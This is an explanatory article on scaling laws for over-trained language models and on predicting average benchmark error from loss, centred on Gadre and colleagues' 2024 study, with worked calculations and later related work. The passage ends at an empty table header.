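# Scaling laws for over-trained language models and for predicting benchmark performance

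## What the study set out to predict, and the models it trained

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Developers of large language models fit these formulas to small training runs and extrapolate to a large run that is usually too expensive to repeat. By 2024, most published laws covered a training recipe that many developers no longer followed, and they predicted loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rather than the benchmark scores people use to compare models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models and proposed two formulas. One predicts the loss of models trained on far more text than the standard recipe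 advises, and the other converts that loss into an average benchmark error.

### Loss, power laws and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its numerical weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens of text held out of training and measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it is 20, the same as if the model gave equal probability to each of twenty possible tokens. Even a small drop in loss, from 3.0 to 2.9 nats, cuts perplexity by almost a tenth.

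In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. Under a pure power law, the loss would approach zero with enough scale, but no model can predict text perfectly. Gadre and colleagues therefore split the loss into an irreducible part E, which no amount of scale removes, and a reducible part that follows the power law: L = E + λC^(−η), where C is training compute and λ and η are constants fitted to data.

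Compute is estimated by counting operations. Running a model with N parameters forward on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations (FLOPs). The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about twice as many. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generation model, explains in its derivation that this is because the backward pass needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. The total is about 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues left out the operations that grow with context length because they are a small part of the total when a model's width is large compared with a twelfth of the context length, as it was for all large models of the time.

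### The Chinchilla result

If C is fixed, so is 6ND, and a developer has to choose between a large model trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues favored large models. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The field moved roughly in that direction. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

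In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between model size and training tokens in three ways. The easiest to picture used nine fixed compute budgets. Within each budget, they varied the model size, adjusted the number of tokens to keep compute constant, and plotted the final loss against size. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models were too small to do well and the budget allowed larger models too little training text. The model with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal one for that budget.

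As the compute budget C grew, the best parameter count N rose as C^0.49 and the best token count D as C^0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and of 0.46 and 0.54, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 and 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over the course of a run. The earlier study had used one schedule length for all its models, which makes a short run look worse than it would with a schedule of its own. With both exponents near one half, a compute budget 100 times larger requires about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a 1-billion-parameter model should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model on 205 billion, which led to the rule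 of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

They then tested the rule at full scale by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

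The result has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts can be read in ways that differ by up to 15.2%, but that the best ratio is near 20 on every reading. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower with cleaner data. In the experiments of Gadre and colleagues, models trained at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all came close to the best loss for their compute, so a developer can move some way off the optimum without raising the loss much.

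### Why developers over-train

Over-training means deliberately going past the compute-optimal ratio. It is unrelated to overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and gets worse on new text. An over-trained model's held-out loss is still falling, but it is higher than the loss a larger model would have reached with the same training compute.

Developers accept this because they have to run the model afterwards. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs a tenth as much compute per token as a 70-billion one. Serving T tokens takes 2NT operations, which exceeds the 6ND used to train the model on D tokens once T is greater than 3D. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, which a popular product could plausibly serve. Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle included serving in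 the Chinchilla calculation and found that heavy expected use favours smaller models trained for longer.

The token multiplier M = D/N, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, measures how heavily a model is over-trained. The table gives the multipliers that Gadre and colleagues list and adds two newer models, whose token counts appear in *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
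|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280B | 300B | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 20 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7B | 2T | 290 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7B | 6T | about 860 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8B | 15T | about 1,900 |

A newer argument for over-training starts from repeated sampling, which means drawing many answers from a model to the same question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets separate caps on training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk, where k is the number of attempts per question). It scores models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if a single attempt succeeds with probability p. A smaller model is less likely to be right on each attempt, but it can make more attempts under the inference cap.

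The evidence comes from 106 model checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, 85 of them from an earlier study and 21 newly trained at high multipliers. The researchers tested them on eight simple tasks, of which four were established benchmarks and four were synthetic sets. With training capped at 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best over-trained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model scored 27.3%. The inference cap allowed the small model about 27 attempts and the large one about two. By the formula C = 6ND, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

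The evidence is limited because all the models have under a billion parameters, and on three of the four established benchmarks even the better models scored very poorly (0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions). Pass@k also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify the right one. The advantage did persist after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, though the optimal amount of over-training was somewhat lower. The direction of the result seems believable, but its size at the scale of commercial models is unknown.

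An appendix to the paper mistakenly gives LLaMA-2 7B's ratio of training tokens to parameters as about 290 times the recommended ratio. The model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14.5 times the recommended 20.

### The two gaps

Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the best split of a training budget between model size and training data, but had not checked whether their formula still worked for models trained on many more tokens than that split called for. In early 2024, a team planning a 7-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens per parameter therefore relied on laws validated near 20. If over-training changed the slope of the power law, and not only its height, predictions from small runs at 20 tokens per parameter would become less accurate as the target model grew.

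The second gap was between loss and usefulness. People choose models by their benchmark scores rather than their loss, and loss can fall smoothly while the score on a given benchmark stays at chance level and then jumps. Gadre and colleagues chose a modest target, the top-1 error (the share of items a model gets wrong) averaged over a group of benchmarks.

### The testbed

Small runs are a poor guide to large ones if the small models are badly configured, so Gadre and colleagues first searched for good configurations. They trained 435 models with 0.01 to 0.5 billion parameters, all at M = 20, varying the width, the number of layers and attention heads, the batch size and the length of the learning-rate warm-up. They then chose four configurations that had among the lowest losses for their compute and followed the overall trend. These had 0.011, 0.079, 0.154 and 0.411 billion parameters.

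They also excluded models trained with between 5.2 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which did better than the trend. They guess that the batch sizes in that range gave these models more optimisation steps than their neighbours. The explanation is plausible, and they report the exclusion openly, but removing points that lie off a line makes the remaining points look more like a line. The exclusion is also why the base sizes jump from 0.011 to 0.079 billion parameters.

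Each base size then went through training at eight multipliers, doubling from 5 to 640, on each of three datasets:

- C4, English-filtered web text, 138 billion tokens
- RedPajama, an open mixture that includes web text, 1.15 trillion tokens
- RefinedWeb, filtered web text, 600 billion tokens

No run repeated any data, which ruled out the 0.411-billion-parameter model at M = 640 on C4, because it would have needed 263 billion tokens. This left 31 small runs on C4 and 32 each on RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The study also trained 1.4-billion-parameter models at M = 20 and at the highest multiplier each dataset could supply (80 for C4, 640 for RedPajama, 320 for RefinedWeb), and one 6.9-billion-parameter model per dataset at M = 20. These nine large runs bring the total to 104.

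The researchers tuned hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, only at M = 20. They reused those settings for every over-trained model, which trained for much longer, and for every model on a new dataset. A developer who tuned separately for M = 640 might reach a lower loss than the models in the testbed did. But a formula that works without retuning takes far less compute to use, and saving compute is the purpose of these predictions.

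The study fitted its formulas to only a handful of runs per dataset and used most of the 104 models to check them. The token and FLOP counts below come from D = MN and C = 6ND, with rounded model sizes.

| Parameters | M | Tokens | FLOPs | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011B | 20 | 0.22B | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | fits both laws |
| 0.011B | 320 | 3.5B | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | fits both laws |
| 0.079B | 20 | 1.6B | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | fits both laws |
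| 0.154B | 20 | 3.1B | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | fits both laws |
| 0.411B | 20 | 8.2B | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | fits both laws |
| 1.4B | 20 | 28B | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | fits the error law only |
| 6.9B | 20 | 138B | 5.7 × 10²¹ | main target |
| 1.4B | 640 | 900B | 7.5 × 10²¹ | main target (RedPajama) |

The five runs used to fit the loss law took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, or about 100 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Fitting the error law also required the sixth run, at 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 1,000 GPU hours. By comparison, one run at 6.9 billion parameters took 17,000 GPU hours.

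Only one of the five runs used to fit the loss law is over-trained, and it uses the smallest model in the set. This model is unusual because its vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens and its width is only 96, so about nine-tenths of its 11 million parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The formula's treatment of over-training is based entirely on comparing this model at 20 and at 320 tokens per parameter. The hardest target has about 127 times as many parameters as this model, twice as many tokens per parameter as its over-trained run, and about 300 times the compute of all five fitting runs combined.

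## Predicting the loss of over-trained models

The loss law that Gadre and colleagues fitted to their five small runs rearranges an older formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had modelled the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. The second term is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss that comes from too little text. A developer usually starts from a compute budget C and then decides how heavily to over-train, so a formula in C and the token multiplier M is more convenient than one in N and D.

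### Deriving the law

The derivation assumes α = β, which implies the equal growth of parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

Since M = D/N, the number of tokens is D = MN. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6MN², and therefore

N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6).

The parameter term A/N^α then becomes A · 6^(α/2) · M^(α/2) · C^(−α/2), and the data term becomes B · 6^(α/2) · M^(−α/2) · C^(−α/2). Both contain the same power of C, which comes out as a common factor. Writing η for α/2, a for A · 6^η and b for B · 6^η gives the over-training law:

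L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) C^(−η)

Taking logarithms of the reducible loss shows why this is useful:

ln(L − E) = ln(aM^η + bM^(−η)) − η ln C

On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, models that share a multiplier fall on a straight line with slope −η. Changing the multiplier shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Gadre and colleagues observed roughly parallel lines in their measurements for multipliers from 20 to 640, then looked for a formula that would produce them.

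If α and β differ, then at a fixed M the parameter term shrinks as C^(−α/2) and the data term as C^(−β/2), so their sum is no longer a single power law. Its slope depends on M, because heavy over-training makes the data term small and the parameter term then determines the slope. The compute-optimal ratio also changes with the compute budget, in proportion to C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

The lines are parallel again if over-training is measured relative to that moving optimum. Dividing the optimal N for a given compute budget by √m and multiplying the optimal D by √m keeps compute the same and gives the model m times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. For constant m, the reducible loss follows a power law with exponent αβ/(α+β), which equals α/2 when α = β. *InfoLaw* (2026), a study of scaling with data mixtures and repeated data, uses this measure. Its algorithm calculates m for a small run,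 then sets the larger model's token budget to keep m the same.

The assumption of equal exponents looks reasonable to within measurement error, though the evidence is mixed. With the original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would about double for every thousandfold increase in compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) quotes a later refit of the same data with exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, which would make the ratio fall by only about 16% over the same increase. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that α moved from 0.20 to 0.48 as they varied a constant added to every parameter count. Counting a model's embedding tables has roughly the same effect as adding such a constant, and those tables make up most of the smallest model in the testbed.

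### A worked example

The table gives the constants for each training dataset. In all three cases the loss is measured on held-out text from C4.

| Training data | E | a | b | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.51 | 141 | 190 | 0.121 |
| RedPajama | 1.84 | 212 | 367 | 0.136 |
| RefinedWeb | 1.73 | 157 | 246 | 0.127 |

Two misprints in the paper can mislead anyone who uses these numbers. The caption of its opening figure defines M as N/D instead of D/N, and the heading of its table of coefficients omits the minus sign in C^(−η).

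Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion RedPajama tokens takes 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹¹, or about 7.6 × 10²¹, FLOPs. Its ratio of tokens to parameters, M, is about 640.

- M^η is 640^0.136, or about 2.41, so aM^η is about 510.
- M^(−η) is about 0.415, so bM^(−η) is about 152.
- C^(−η) is about 0.00106.

The reducible loss is (510 + 152) × 0.00106, or about 0.70, and adding E gives a predicted loss of 2.54. The parameter term contributes about 0.54 of the reducible loss and the data term contributes 0.16, so training the same model on more text can lower the loss by at most another 0.16 nats.

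The next table compares this model with two others at M = 20, using the same constants.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trained | 1.4B | 900B | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 2.54 |
| Same compute, M = 20 | 7.9B | 159B | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 2.44 |
| Same loss, M = 20 | 4.3B | 87B | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 2.54 |

Over-training raises the loss by about 0.11 nats at this budget. The small model needs 3.3 times the training compute of a 4.3-billion-parameter model with the same loss, and because the lines are parallel, the law implies the same factor at every scale. The small model uses about a third as much compute per generated token, so it makes up for the extra training compute after generating roughly 900 billion tokens.

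These figures are approximate because the published constants are rounded. Rounding η to three decimal places can by itself change the predicted loss by about 0.016 nats, or 0.6%.

### How accurate the predictions were

The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss for the 1.4-billion-parameter model at M = 640. The error was also 0.7% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model at M = 20. The five fitting runs took about 300 times less compute than training the first model and about 240 times less than training the second.

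An error of 0.7% is about 0.018 nats. Because 1.84 nats of the loss are the constant E, the error is about 2.5% of the part that scale can change. At the fitted exponent, that is equivalent to misjudging the compute budget by 20%. The error is still small compared with the 0.11 nats that over-training adds to the loss, so the law is accurate enough to inform the choice between the two models in the example.

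The result may also depend on the choice of fitting runs. The law's four constants were fitted to only five measurements, so it was almost certain to match those measurements closely, and only the extrapolation tests it. Gadre and colleagues also fitted the law to many other subsets of their models, with 5 to 29 runs in each. Error tended to fall as the subsets included more runs and used more compute, and the default five did well for the compute they used. A developer who picked a different set of five low-compute runs should probably expect a larger error.

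The fitted values of E are another sign that five runs constrain the constants loosely. E should depend only on the validation text, which was the same for all three datasets, but the estimates range from 1.51 to 1.84.

### Where the law failed

The law did not hold for under-trained models, as runs at M = 5 did not follow the trend of the others. Gadre and colleagues think tuning settings such as batch size and warm-up for short runs might fix this.

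The law also underestimates the best multiplier. The expression aM^η + bM^(−η) is smallest at M = (b/a)^(1/(2η)), which gives 3.4 tokens per parameter for C4, 7.4 for RedPajama and 5.9 for RefinedWeb. In the measurements, M = 5 was too low to be competitive, and the best models had multipliers between 10 and 80. This is probably because every run used to fit the law had M of at least 20 and the researchers tuned their settings at M = 20. The law is therefore unsuitable for choosing a compute-optimal ratio, although the error has little practical effect because the curve is so flat near its minimum. At the budget in the example, the predicted losses at M = 7.4 and M = 20 differ by only 0.005 nats.

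The choice of validation text mattered much more. The headline result for the RedPajama model uses text from C4. On RedPajama's own validation text, the prediction error was 15.4%, and the model did better than predicted. Gadre and colleagues suggest that a longer training run is more likely to include near-duplicates of the validation text, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the measured loss partly reflects memorisation, and the law may be the better guide to performance on new text.

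They also looked for cases where the law fails by evaluating models trained on English-filtered C4 on very different text. Errors were high for large models on programming languages and on Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text in which a placeholder replaces rare words. German was much more predictable, even though the filter should have removed most German from the training data, but its maximum error of 7.6% was still ten times the headline error. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for why the law worked better on German than on code, so a developer who cares about a particular kind of text would need to check the law on that text.

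### Much higher multipliers

LLaMA-3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, well outside the range that Gadre and colleagues tested. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested higher ratios, training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000, which took 1.5 trillion tokens. The highest ratio was 1,000 for the 370-million-parameter model and 500 for the 2.5-billion one, and the 6-billion one was trained only at 20.

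Loss kept falling as training data increased to 10,000 tokens per parameter, with no sign of a point where extra text stops helping. For ratios from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, the lines of loss against compute were nearly parallel, which independently supports the main idea of the over-training law.

The trouble came when they fitted the Chinchilla formula, with α and β free, to progressively wider sets of runs.

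| Runs included | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 |

The constants change a great deal as the fit includes longer runs. An irreducible loss of 0.17 nats would mean that a perfect model would have a perplexity of about 1.2 on text, which is not believable. The formula fitted to ordinary ratios also overestimates the benefit of more data. For a 150-million-parameter model going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the predicted drop in loss is about 0.56 nats with the first row's constants and about 0.34 with the last row's.

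Even the fit to all the data did not match the long 150-million-parameter runs well. Sardana and colleagues concluded that the formula is not flexible enough to describe small and large models at once. That conclusion is complicated by the run at 10,000 tokens per parameter, which used a batch six times larger than the others at that size. Still, I expect the over-training law to fit these runs poorly too, because it is a less flexible special case of the same formula.

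This also affects how much compute over-training can save. Sardana and colleagues calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens could save 28% of total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. Their calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which come from runs at ordinary ratios of text to parameters. If those constants overstate the value of extra text, the real saving is smaller.

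### The cost of tuning

The over-training law depends on well-configured small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much hyperparameter search this requires. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, it was too noisy to estimate; with 64, it was clear but imprecise; and with 256, it was accurate.

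Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model therefore ends up further above its best possible loss than a badly tuned large one, which distorts the slope. Forcing the two exponents to be equal mattered less. It slightly improved predictions for the test models and worsened them for the validation models, so α = β is probably not the weak point of the over-training law.

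These results help to explain why Gadre and colleagues got good predictions from so few runs. They had already searched 435 configurations, and the 300-fold saving in compute excludes that search. If the search was spread evenly over the 130 architectures they list, it took roughly 10²¹ FLOPs, about 40 times as much as the five fitting runs. They also ran smaller searches at 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. A team can reuse a search for many predictions, as Gadre and colleagues did across three datasets, but a team without one to reuse would save far less than a factor of 300.

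Batch size is one setting that probably should have changed with the multiplier. Schaipp replaces the data term of the Chinchilla formula with separate terms for batch size and number of training steps, and finds that the best batch size grows as about D^0.57. Under that fit, the best batch size is about 0.55 million tokens for 28 billion training tokens, close to the 0.52 million that Gadre and colleagues list for their 1.4-billion-parameter model, and about 3.9 million for 900 billion training tokens. The fit comes from a different training setup, so these values are only rough, but it suggests that the over-training law predicts the loss of a fixed recipe, and that a retuned model could reach a lower loss than predicted.

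### What pre-training loss misses

After this first stage of training, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. A law for pre-training loss helps predict the quality of the fine-tuned model only if models with lower pre-training loss also tend to be better after fine-tuning.

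Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints saved at different points in the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Its performance had dropped to the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

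The effect appeared above about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter, so the larger models may not have been trained on enough tokens for their size to show it.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in token count. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, and beyond some point this extra damage outweighed the benefit of further training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best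 learning rate for each model removed the problem on some tasks but not others.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate. Their explanation is based on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. Large training steps are unstable where the loss surface is sharp, so a high learning rate keeps a model in flatter regions, and lowering the rate lets it settle into sharper ones. When fine-tuning then moves the weights, a sharper model loses more of what it had learned.

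The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it at the end. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, even as the number of training tokens grew, and rose quickly once the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model with a similar schedule, showed the same jump in sharpness.

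I find this convincing as a partial explanation. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The final learning rate also cannot fully explain the fragility, because the rate fell to zero in all of the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. The time spent at low rates may matter too.

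Over-training can still be worthwhile despite this fragility. Roberts and colleagues also found over-trained models harder to fine-tune, but still recommended over-training when users will sample many answers. Rofin and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task, and ending pre-training with a higher learning rate or a shorter decay. A developer who changes the decay would have to refit the loss law, because its constants describe models trained on one schedule.

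## From loss to average benchmark error

A developer who has predicted a model's loss still needs to know how well the model will do on benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues plotted the average top-1 error of their small models against loss on C4 text. For each training dataset, the points lay close to a smooth curve, which they described with a second formula:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to data. Perplexity (PP) is e^L, so exp(−γL) is the same as PP^(−γ). Moving ε to the other side gives

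ε − Err = k·PP^(−γ)

The gap between ε and a model's error is therefore a power law in perplexity. With the constants for RedPajama, halving the perplexity multiplies the gap by about 1.6.

### What the constants mean

The constant ε is the error of a model with very high loss, so it should be close to the error from guessing. Of the 17 benchmarks in the average, eight ask for a free-form answer, which guessing almost never gets right, five offer four options, and four offer two. Guessing therefore gives an average error of about 81%. The fitted values of ε are slightly higher, at 85% to 87%. The gap makes little difference in practice, because even the smallest RedPajama model has a predicted loss of about 5.4, at which the formula gives an error of 81%.

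The constant γ sets how strongly the error responds to the loss. For RedPajama it is 0.715, so each drop of 0.1 nats widens the gap by about 7%. The same drop therefore reduces error more when the loss is already low, by about 0.3 percentage points at a loss of 5.4 and about 2.7 points at a loss of 2.54. The last constant, k, is the gap at zero loss. No model reaches zero loss, so k has no practical meaning of its own.

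A special case of the formula can be derived from first principles. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) considered a task that a model passes only if it gets all ℓ tokens of an answer right. The chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−ℓL), so the error is 1 − PP^(−ℓ). This is the error law with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. At a loss of 0.5 nats per token, a model would get one token right 61% of the time but five in a row only 8%. Schaeffer et al. acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the accuracy of GPT-3 models on arithmetic did fall roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

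The derivation does not apply to the benchmark average. A γ of 0.715 would correspond to an answer shorter than one token, and L is the loss on web text rather than on the answers. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly just by ranking the right option first. The error law is probably best seen as an empirical curve with a convenient shape.

### From compute to error

Predicting the error of a large model takes three steps:

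1. Fit the loss law to the compute, token multiplier and measured loss of the five small runs.
2. Fit the error law to the measured loss and average error of those runs and of the 1.4-billion-parameter model at M = 20.
3. Put the large model's compute and multiplier into the loss law, and put the resulting loss into the error law.

This procedure assumes that model size and over-training affect the average error only through the loss. Two models trained on the same data should have the same error if they have the same loss, even if one is small and heavily over-trained and the other is large.

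For RedPajama, ε is 0.857 and k is 2.21. The over-trained model from the earlier example, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, had a predicted loss of 2.54.

- exp(−0.715 × 2.54) is about 0.163.
- Multiplying by 2.21 gives a gap of 0.36.
- The predicted error is 0.857 − 0.36, or about 50%.

The 7.9-billion-parameter model with the same training compute had a predicted loss of 2.44, which gives an error of about 47%. Over-training at this budget therefore raises the error by a little under three percentage points, but the over-trained model needs less than a fifth as much compute per generated token.

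Setting L to the irreducible loss, E = 1.84, gives the lowest error that the two laws allow, about 26%, for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text of this kind. There is little reason to trust this figure. The best RedPajama model in the testbed has a predicted loss of 2.46, and by the loss law it would take more than half a million times as much compute to come within 0.1 nats of E. The figure also depends heavily on E, which the small runs constrain only loosely. With the C4 estimate of 1.51, it would be 11%. For any loss below about 1.3, the formula even gives a negative error.

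### Choosing the benchmarks

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks from LLM-Foundry, an open evaluation suite. They kept a task if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models, whatever its multiplier or training dataset, scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. This left 17 tasks and excluded MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance.

The rule uses only small models, so a developer can apply it before training a large one. But it favours tasks on which small models already show progress, which are presumably the easiest to extrapolate. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, point out that Gadre and colleagues claim predictability only for an average over many carefully selected tasks.

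The selection seems to matter less than this suggests. When Gadre and colleagues averaged all 46 tasks, the prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models was still under 3%. When they tried stricter thresholds, the error stayed below 10% until they required a small model to beat chance by about 35 points or more. However, the 46-task average is easier to predict in one respect, because a task on which every model guesses adds a nearly constant amount to it.

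The average gives every task equal weight, so a set of 32 questions called Novel Concepts counts as much as a set of more than 20,000 questions drawn from Wikidata. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, counts twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

### How close the predictions came

The main target was the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six fitting runs combined. The table gives each dataset's predicted loss and error, calculated from the published constants, and the relative prediction error for the 17-task average. The last column comes from fits that left out the 1.4-billion-parameter run.

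| Training data | Predicted loss | Predicted error | Relative prediction error | Without the 1.4B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.29 | 48% | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| RedPajama | 2.46 | 48% | 0.05% | 10.64% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.42 | 46% | 2.94% | 15.79% |

The headline RedPajama result is too good to be representative. Its error of 0.05% is about 0.02 percentage points. One more correct answer on Novel Concepts would change the 17-task average by 0.18 points, more than seven times as much. The loss prediction for the same model was off by 0.7%, enough to move the predicted benchmark error by about half a point, so the error law must have been off by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

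Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter run shows how much the accuracy of these predictions depends on luck. Without that run, the largest RedPajama model in the fit has a loss of about 3.2 by the loss law, so the error law has to extrapolate from 3.2 to 2.46, rather than from 2.8. The longer extrapolation raised the prediction error to 10.64% (about five percentage points) for RedPajama and to 15.79% for RefinedWeb, but barely changed it for C4. Although the three fits used the same model sizes and method, a developer who had seen only the C4 result would have concluded that the larger run was unnecessary. I would put very little weight on any one close match, and would plan for an error of around 3% even with the larger run.

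The result for the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model supports that estimate. The prediction was off by 3.6%, or about 1.8 percentage points. The error in its predicted loss accounts for at most half a point, so most of the miss came from the second law. The miss is also two-thirds as large as the difference in error between the over-trained model and its 7.9-billion-parameter alternative. The method can therefore show roughly how much over-training raises benchmark error, but it isn't accurate enough to choose between two models with similar error.

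Developers may care more about ranking candidate models than about their exact scores. Gadre and colleagues ranked the nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters by predicted and by measured error, and found a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but three of the nine were runs used to fit the error laws, and the models differed a great deal in training compute, which makes them easier to rank than models with similar budgets.

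When Gadre and colleagues tried many other sets of fitting runs, they generally needed more compute to predict error as accurately as they predicted loss.

### What the average hides

The same method predicted individual benchmarks much less accurately. The next table gives the relative prediction errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. OpenBook QA, a set of elementary science questions, is not one of the 17 tasks in the average.

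| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
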